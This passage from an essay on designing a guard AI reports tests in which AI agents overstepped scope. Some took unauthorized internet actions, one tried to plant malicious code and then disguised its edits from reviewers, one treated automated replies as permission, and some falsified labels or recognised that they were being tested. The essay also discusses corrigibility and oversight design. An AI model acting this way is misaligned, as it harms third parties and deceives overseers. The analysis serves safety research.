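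OpenAI later tested agents with a simulated message board that contained instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials, and Astra followed them in none.

### Two outside tests that reached the internet

On July 21, 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cybersecurity ability. A week later, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of those tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run 122 attempts by seven models to break into simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

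Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had no breaches, but only 44 runs between them. A model with nine clean runs could still have a breach rate of up to 28%, so this is weak evidence in their favour. The rate for Mythos 5 is also uncertain, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

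AISI had deliberately switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access to download tools. The instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI (2026) points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's scope.

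Unclear instructions explain part of this, but AISI says some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which suggests it expected people to object. AISI isn't sure when, or whether, the agent understood that those people were real, so I would call this probable disobedience made easier by unclear instructions.

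A much simpler case of misjudgement occurred the same month. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told a model to attack a fictional target and said that it had no internet access. But Irregular had set up the test wrongly, and the model could reach the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model broke into. OpenAI concluded that the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. The instruction was clear, and the model apparently meant to follow it.

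### Astra's simulated attacks

AISI drew on these incidents to design a new test, in which language models simulated the entire internet. The model under test got a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. It counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the challenge. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

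Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but less safe than Sol in AISI's. One reason may be that AISI counted completed attacks, so a less capable model could have scored better because its attempts failed. But the result also shows that a zero in one test proves little about another. Astra never attacked the planted service in ExploitGym, yet it attacked simulated software projects in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. OpenAI warns that its zero is only limited evidence about other tasks.

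The wording of the limit made a large difference. OpenAI reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. This is lower than 29.2%, but the two figures may come from different sets of runs. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. So unclear instructions account for most of the breaches. The remaining two still matter, because the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 1.3%. At that rate, a guard AI that inspected 10,000 projects a year would overstep about 130 times.

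Even when the instructions were unclear, Astra had usually thought about the limit. In runs chosen as more likely to lead to a breach, it considered the scope in its reasoning every time. OpenAI says that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated messages (27%). The automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in some cases Astra took this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It recognised in its reasoning that its authority was in question and decided in its own favour, which is close to disobedience.

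Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, in Punto Informatico, links the decision to the same concern about unauthorised attacks, but gives no counts or test conditions. The decision shows that a company may hold back a model over scope breaches, but it doesn't show whether this model misjudged its limits, disobeyed them or had unclear ones.

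By December 2026, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it and GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. This tested the models' ability, since breaking into the network was their assigned task. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that they had no internet access. The newer model completed only 12 runs and the older one 11, and a setup mistake gave both more access at the start than AISI had intended. Still, a guard AI built on a model this capable would be harder to contain if it tried to cross a limit.

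AISI and OpenAI switched off classifiers in these tests to see what the models would do without them, so the breach rates don't estimate how often breaches would happen with ordinary users. They may be closer to the guard AI's rate in actual use, because a filter that blocked material on security flaws would stop the guard AI from doing its job.

### When the AI recognises a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the AI knew it was being tested, because it may behave differently outside the test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's reasoning did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

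In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't treat this difference as strong evidence of improvement. It had only three days for testing, and it believes that, with awareness this high, low rates of misbehaviour don't provide substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Suppose the guard AI goes through 1,000 trials without a breach and recognises half of them as tests. If it behaved well in those only because it recognised them, 500 informative trials remain, and the upper bound on its breach rate doubles to 0.6%. Even fewer trials are informative if it also recognised some of the others without writing so in its reasoning. If it recognised all 1,000, the trials give no bound on its breach rate in real inspections.

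Excluding trials in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects for test awareness, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When OpenAI excluded such trials from its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that awareness didn't produce the whole improvement. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next* objects more broadly to basing claims about alignment on counts from mundane tasks.

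Recognising a test can also make an AI behave worse. If Astra attacked simulated software projects because it correctly judged that nobody could get hurt, AISI's results would be weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But OpenAI notes that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting out of scope. An AI that is careful only when it believes its surroundings are real could therefore do harm if it mistakes them for a test.

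The best remedy is to make tests hard to tell from real work. OpenAI checked its replayed tasks by showing a language model one real record and one simulated record and asking which was real. The model wrongly picked the simulated Astra record 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The guard AI's testers should be able to do better, because all its inspections take place on the same sealed machine. They can take the files from a real inspection, change one permission or plant one password, and run the inspection again. The guard AI would then have few clues about whether an inspection was real or a test.

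The governments therefore have an outside team test every new version of the guard AI before use, with at least 10,000 trials across as many scenarios as the team can write. Some of the test inspections are impossible to complete, and the guard AI gets full marks for saying so. After a breach, the team works out whether the cause was misjudgement, disobedience or unclear instructions before anyone retrains the model. A version that knowingly crosses a limit doesn't go into use. The team keeps slipping altered inspections in among the real ones while the guard AI is in use.

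## Deciding what the AI does when its definition gives no answer

Even a guard AI that has passed every test will eventually inspect a project that its rules don't clearly allow or forbid. Its developers can't foresee what that project will be, but they can decide beforehand what the AI should do. Researchers disagree about how much an AI has to understand about human values to handle such cases well.

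### Whether the gaps need human values

Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can make a powerful AI safe first and give it human values afterwards. Any AI that acts in the world affects it, so its limits have to rule out effects that are large or dangerous, and which effects count as large or dangerous depends on what people value.

In his example, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. Killing every human is a trivial change in comparison, if change is measured by how much mass moves. An AI that only tried to keep its physical impact small might therefore kill everyone if that helped it correct the orbits. People care a great deal about surviving and hardly at all about the orbits, but the AI could not learn this from measurements of mass or distance.

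Armstrong also lists chaotic changes in the weather among the large effects that people don't mind. One reader objected that people would mind these changes if they could control them. For example, if an AI could see that running a fan would steer a hurricane towards a city, it ought to leave the fan off. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to the same weather arriving six days later. The exchange rather supports his argument, because an AI needs to know what people value to tell those two changes apart.

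The strawberry task has a similar gap. If the AI builds tiny machines to copy the strawberry, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use them afterwards. Armstrong concludes that an AI able to do such tasks safely would already know so much about human preferences that aligning it fully would take little more work.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a safe AI needs some knowledge of human values, but he considers this a weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already contained a lot of that knowledge. Shah thinks an AI can do what a person with good motives would do when working for somebody else, which doesn't require answering every exotic moral question.

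Armstrong asked another participant in the discussion what an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people use, and both would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah answered this too, saying the AI should describe the two possibilities and ask people which they want. If it can predict that their answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how they would like to be asked. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can choose at random or take an average. If there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess about what they would prefer. Shah assumed this last situation would be rare.

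The participant Armstrong had asked compared two instructions that an employer called Alice might give an assistant. She could ask it to help as much as possible while avoiding anything she would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask it to turn all her preferences into a formula and then do whatever scores highest, however strange the situation. The first job is much easier, and misunderstanding it is much less likely to end in disaster.

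Shah has the better case on the guard AI's own conduct, because Armstrong's argument is about an unconfined AI, and an AI on a sealed machine has few opportunities to disturb the planets. But the guard AI also has to judge whether other AIs are dangerous, and what counts as dangerous depends on human values just as much when its machine is sealed. It can leave the hard cases to officials, as Shah suggests, if the officials can judge them well.

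### Overseers whom someone has misled

Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, doubts that people would always be reliable. In one of his examples, a person about to make a decision gets a message from a friend containing a new moral argument. The person's AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated the friend. Passing the message on may let the hostile AI manipulate the person too, but withholding it gives the person's own AI control over which arguments the person hears.

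Shah answered that the AI should explain its worry and let the person decide. Dai replied that careless people would then fall for the manipulation and careful people would stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah suggested that the AI could point out that the message was one-sided, or that a different message would have convinced the person of the opposite. Dai objected that people also fall for bad counterarguments, including those their own AI finds.

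Shah thinks most of these cases are a separate problem. An AI that injects someone with heroin because the person will then want more of it has misunderstood what people want, but an AI that can't protect its user from a clever argument may still understand what the user wants. He considers manipulation worth worrying about, but guessed that failure to align AI was about 100 times as likely as manipulation to be an existential problem. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. Shah called his own numbers "very fake", and neither he nor Dai had data that could narrow the gap between their estimates.

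Dai also doubted Shah's suggestion that laws and institutions could deal with some of these problems. He pointed out that governments could have stockpiled good reusable masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and mailed them to everyone at low cost, but didn't.

A case like Dai's could arise with the guard AI when a project's owner gives an official a technical argument that the project is harmless. The owner knows the project best, so the argument may be right, but the owner's AI may also have written it to persuade that particular official. The governments can make this kind of manipulation harder by having two officials from different countries judge each report separately, using the guard AI's evidence and the owner's answers to a fixed list of questions. The same answers would then have to mislead both officials.

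The guard AI could also mislead officials by wording a question in a way that steers them toward a particular answer. The participant who wrote about Alice suggested that an AI shouldn't word its questions. It would only decide when to send one, and people would then examine data from inside the AI to see what the problem was. This requires tools that can interpret a neural network's internal data. The guard AI's fixed report form is a cruder way to get some of the same protection.

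Armstrong doesn't expect that asking people will work forever. On AXRP, he called it a practical stopgap for systems much less intelligent than humans. He would like AIs eventually to extend human feedback in ways that people would consider an improvement. An AI that could do this might not need to wait for an answer, but it would have to extend the idea of good feedback correctly before using that idea to extend anything else.

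### A model that will be ready in an hour

Suppose the guard AI is inspecting a small training run that uses a new, very efficient method and is only just above the governments' computing threshold. The governments' list of dangerous abilities includes automating AI research. In all the guard AI's examples, models that could improve training code could also do the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing what to study. A saved copy of the new model is excellent at improving training code but poor at everything else.

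On a strict reading of the list, this model is harmless because it can't do the whole job. On a broad reading, it is dangerous because the part it can do is enough to speed up AI research enormously. This is a case of model splintering. Training ends in an hour, so the officials have that long to respond before the owner puts the model on the internet for anyone to copy.

### Stopping to ask

The usual advice for an AI in doubt is to do nothing and ask, and this advice has some mathematical support. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all theories of learning assume that no single mistake is too harmful, so a learner can try everything and see what works. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and argues that an AI in a high-stakes job should have a designated supervisor it can ask.

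*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to do well in an unfamiliar world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar situations. The number of questions it asks grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of decisions it makes. If it grew with the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%). The agent's regret, a measure of the reward it loses by not knowing the best behaviour from the start, also grows sublinearly.

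This is encouraging for the guard AI's routine work, where most inspections resemble earlier ones. It helps less with the small model, because the guard AI has seen nothing similar. The officials may not know the answer either.

They may also not answer in time. The participant who proposed doing nothing as the default said that people would be responsible for keeping such an AI out of jobs where it must decide quickly and inaction is dangerous, like driving a car or running an electricity grid. Guarding against dangerous AIs can easily become such a job. If the guard AI asks its question while the officials are asleep, the training run continues, and by morning the model is on thousands of computers, just as if the guard AI had decided it was harmless.

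The owner also decides when training ends, so an owner who wants to avoid an inspection can have it end in the middle of the night on a public holiday. The guard AI should therefore ask as soon as it finds two readings that disagree, even if the run still has weeks to go. Asking early wouldn't help with a training method so efficient that the whole run takes an afternoon.

### Acting only where the readings agree

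An AI can avoid some questions by acting only when every plausible reading of its instructions permits the action. The supporter of the do-nothing default described a version in which the AI checks each plan against a list of bad descriptions, such as "I'm causing destruction" or "my supervisor wouldn't like this", and rejects any plan that matches one by more than 1%.

Another participant objected that if an AI searches for plans that pass such a list, it will tend to find plans that are bad for a reason nobody wrote down. A list is safer as a check on plans the AI produced some other way, because the AI is then not searching for gaps in it.

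Requiring the readings to agree before the AI acts also treats doing nothing as neutral. Under the strict reading, reporting the small model would waste the officials' time and hold up a harmless project, but under the broad reading the report is essential. The readings disagree, so the guard AI stays silent. For an AI whose only action is to send a report, this rule guards against needless reports when it should guard against missed ones.

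A softer rule combines the readings. The table gives invented values to a report on the small model, with silence counting as zero.

| | Strict reading: model is harmless | Broad reading: model is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | −1 | 100 | 49.5 |

Reporting has the better average because an unnecessary report does little harm and a missed danger does a lot. This would be true even if the guard AI gave the broad reading a weight of only 2%. But someone has to choose the 1 and the 100, and that choice is a value judgement of the kind Armstrong says an AI can't avoid.

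On AXRP, Armstrong suggests taking the logarithm of how well each reading is satisfied and adding the results. Suppose an AI has 100 units of material to divide between two goals and gives x units to the first. It would then maximise

log(x) + log(100 − x)

which is highest at x = 50. If either goal gets nothing, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the AI never abandons one goal completely. Armstrong observes that most people have no fixed rate at which they would trade human lives for the *Mona Lisa*, but almost any rate they might settle on leaves a world with both people and art. Even an AI that wants paperclips could share the world with people on these terms.

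The method fails when two readings are exact opposites. If one reading gives an action the value v, the other gives it −v, so every action averages zero and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another. A rule that requires agreement does no better, because any action that is better on one reading is worse on the other. Logarithms don't help either, because no division of the material even partly satisfies both readings. Armstrong's example is a goal of causing extreme suffering, which nobody can usefully combine with a goal of human happiness.

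AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pressed him on how easily such opposites arise. Suppose someone has always wanted a higher bank balance. That fits both "higher is better" and "higher is better until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and then lower is better". Once the record reaches that length, the two rules are opposites, and averaging them leaves no preference for any balance over another.

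Armstrong gave several answers. A real reversal should leave some trace in what people say and do, so the AI can ignore one that leaves none, just as people ignore the rule that sunrises will stop on Tuesday. People also tend to say, when asked, that they don't want their values to flip for no reason. And many odd readings cancel out, because for every reading in which a value v suddenly disappears, there is one in which it doubles, and the average of 0 and 2v is v. These answers don't deal with a well-supported reading that is the opposite of another, and Armstrong described cautious combination as a placeholder, not a complete method.

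If the guard AI's overseers were rival governments, they might define "security" in opposite ways. One might count any delay to the other's AI projects as a gain for security, while the other might count it as an equal loss. Averaging the two would cancel them out and give the guard AI no guidance. The governments have to agree on what the word means themselves or leave it out of the mandate.

### Generating several readings and choosing one

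An AI that can't combine its interpretations of a definition can still present them for a person to choose from. Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept sensibly to situations where its original definition no longer works. Researchers at Aligned AI, the company where he went to work on this, divided the task into two steps. First, a network learns several rules that all fit its labelled examples but disagree about new, unlabelled cases. Then a person picks the intended rule.

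Aligned AI published a test of the first step, based on Armstrong's example of faces with "happy" or "sad" written on them. The word matches the expression in all the labelled pictures but only some of the unlabelled ones. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures that are mismatched. An algorithm has to produce one classifier that goes by the face and another that goes by the word, without being told which pictures are mismatched.

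An algorithm can score 0.75 on this test by behaving mostly at random. When the company announced the test, its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged about 0.9 across mix rates from 0% to 30%. In a separate demonstration, the method learned to tell smiles from frowns even though every labelled smile had a red bar under it and every labelled frown had a blue one. Networks learn to recognise a coloured bar much more easily than an expression, so this result is some evidence against the worry that they always learn the simplest rule.

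Two classifiers are enough for these pictures because people built the test around two features. One reader pointed out that an algorithm could do well by sorting the pictures into four groups and pairing the groups. If that didn't work, he added, it might suggest that an AI needs more than two classifiers to be ready for every way a concept could split. The small model differs from its predecessors in size, method and mix of abilities, and nobody can be sure which of these differences will matter.

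*CoinRun* tried the method on the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The new agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. By comparing what it saw with its earlier training, it produced two possible goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. In another version, a person looked at two pictures, each showing success at one of the goals, and chose the one with the coin. After some further practice, the agent in this version got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

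Averaging worked here because an agent can meet both goals by getting the coin and then running right. The single human answer roughly doubled the improvement. The agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent had run past, which is better evidence that it had learned the intended goal than the percentages are. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the results come from a company testing its own proprietary algorithm in one simple game.

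In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later explained how a version of the algorithm works. ACE trains two or more classifiers together and requires all of them to get the labelled examples right. For each unlabelled case, it calculates how likely they are to disagree. If the first classifier gives a 70% probability to "harmless" and the second gives 80% to "dangerous", the chance of that disagreement is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. ACE then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently, but only about the cases where disagreement is most likely.

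The number of cases ACE selects depends on a guess about the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and an assumed rate of 10%, it would select 100, normally 50 for each direction of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 100% on six collections of images or text, and compared ACE with two other methods. DivDis trains the classifiers to give statistically independent answers, and D-BAT trains them to disagree about everything.

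| Method | Where it did best |
|---|---|
| ACE, assuming at least 10% | True rate of 10%; less well as the rate rose |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% | True rates of 50% and above; poor below 50% |
| DivDis | True rate of 50% |
| D-BAT | True rate of 100% |

Each method therefore depends on an assumption about how often the readings differ in new cases. ACE's assumption is at least an explicit number that developers can change, and Daniels and colleagues propose ways to estimate that number without labels. They used the correct answers to match each classifier to a human concept, so the comparison tests whether the candidates included the right reading, not whether anyone would have picked it.

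Once the candidates exist, choosing between them can take few labelled examples. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which introduced DivDis, 16 labelled cases were enough to find the better of two classifiers. Both supporters and critics of these methods say the hard part is producing the right candidate. Armstrong said on AXRP that once an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making real people happy, most of the problem is solved.

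Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, independently tested DivDis and D-BAT. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had the wrong mix of cases for the method. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Going beyond two candidates brought no meaningful improvement, which counts against training many classifiers to cover many possible readings. If the right rule isn't among the candidates, human advice at the second step can't add it. The study came out before the full account of ACE, so it doesn't show whether ACE has the same weaknesses to the same degree.

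The guard AI would need unlabelled cases in which its readings differ, but these would be rare. If 5 runs in 10,000 produced a model that was excellent at improving training code and poor at the rest of research, the mix rate would be 0.05%. The lowest rate that Daniels and colleagues tested was 200 times higher. Developers could raise the rate by collecting harmless models with unusual combinations of abilities, but they would have to guess which combinations a future project might have.

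If the guard AI did have both readings ready, it could make much better use of the officials' hour by showing them two past or invented cases on which the readings differ and asking which one they would want it to report. Their answer would settle how to treat the small model and every later model like it, whereas an answer about the small model alone might not settle how to treat the next one.

### When nobody answers

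The table shows what each approach would do about the small model.

| Approach | During the hour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The guard AI sends a question while training continues | If nobody answers, the owner releases the model |
| Act only where readings agree | The guard AI stays silent | The officials never learn of the problem |
| Combine the readings | The guard AI sends a report | The result depends on values that someone has to choose |
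| Generate readings and choose | The officials answer one question about the rule | The right reading may be missing, and someone must still answer |
| Revise the definition on a schedule | Nothing changes before the next review | The revision comes too late for this model |

None of these stops the release if the officials are asleep. Shah advises making a best guess at such moments, but that would mean letting the guard AI halt the run, which its mandate forbids. The officials can avoid this by ordering in advance that, if an urgent report gets no answer within 45 minutes, staff at the computing centre pause the run, save its state and keep the model offline for 24 hours.

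Whether this is worth doing depends on how often the reports are right. Suppose 1 in 20 is, as in the earlier example of false alarms. If c is the cost of holding up a harmless project for a day, and H is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, a pause is worthwhile when

0.05 × H > 0.95 × c

so H has to be more than 19 times c. A model that could cause a catastrophe easily meets that condition. In fact, if H is large enough, the same calculation would justify almost anything, including bombing the computing centre. The governments should therefore restrict the advance order to a pause that they can reverse, whatever the calculation gives.

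The order gives the guard AI some power, because it could cause a pause by marking a report urgent when it expected no answer. A company could also plant alarming files in a competitor's project to get it paused. The governments can limit both risks by allowing only one automatic pause per run, keeping two officials on duty at all hours, and reviewing every pause caused by a lack of reply. If the officials often fail to reply, the governments should add more officials rather than give the guard AI more authority.

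### Who may change the definition

After the hour ends, the governments still have to decide whether "automate AI research" covers the small model. The quarterly review of the computing threshold is a natural time to do this. Developers can then add the correctly labeled case to the guard AI's examples. Even a modest number of such cases could help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents in CoinRun ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in random places.

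Governments can also keep difficult cases from arising. Armstrong mentions this possibility for human rights, where people might choose not to create beings that would blur the line between humans and everything else. Similarly, governments could require approval for new training methods at the centres they inspect, which would give them time to update the definition before the methods were used. This would also slow harmless research, and it would not cover projects elsewhere.

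An AI might resist a revision or try to influence it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it, including by changing its goals. Armstrong said on AXRP that many approaches to corrigibility replace one goal with another, then try to prevent the bad behaviour this tends to cause. He would prefer an AI that treats each correction as new information about what people wanted all along. A guard AI built this way would have less reason to defend its old definition, but it might still try to steer the officials towards the answer it expected.

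The guard AI may therefore tell the governments that a term has several readings and show them cases where the readings differ. It must not propose new wording or recommend a reading. Project owners may send evidence to the review, but they must send it to all the governments at once, and every government can see what the others received.

A permanent change to the definition needs the agreement of every participating government. Because this lets one government block a change that the others think urgent, any two governments can add an ability to the list for 30 days, but they can't remove one this way. While a report on a run in its own territory is pending, a government can't vote on the term in question. Neither procedure can give the guard AI new powers. A careless addition to the list could flood the officials with reports, and the advance order could hold up some harmless projects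 for a day, but the guard AI still couldn't search new places or halt anything itself.

Before a new definition takes effect, the developers run the retrained guard AI on all its past cases and list every one where its answer has changed. The governments must approve each change, because a revision meant for one small model could also change how the guard AI treats a hundred others. The outside team then tests the retrained version from the beginning, and the old version stays in use until the team finishes.
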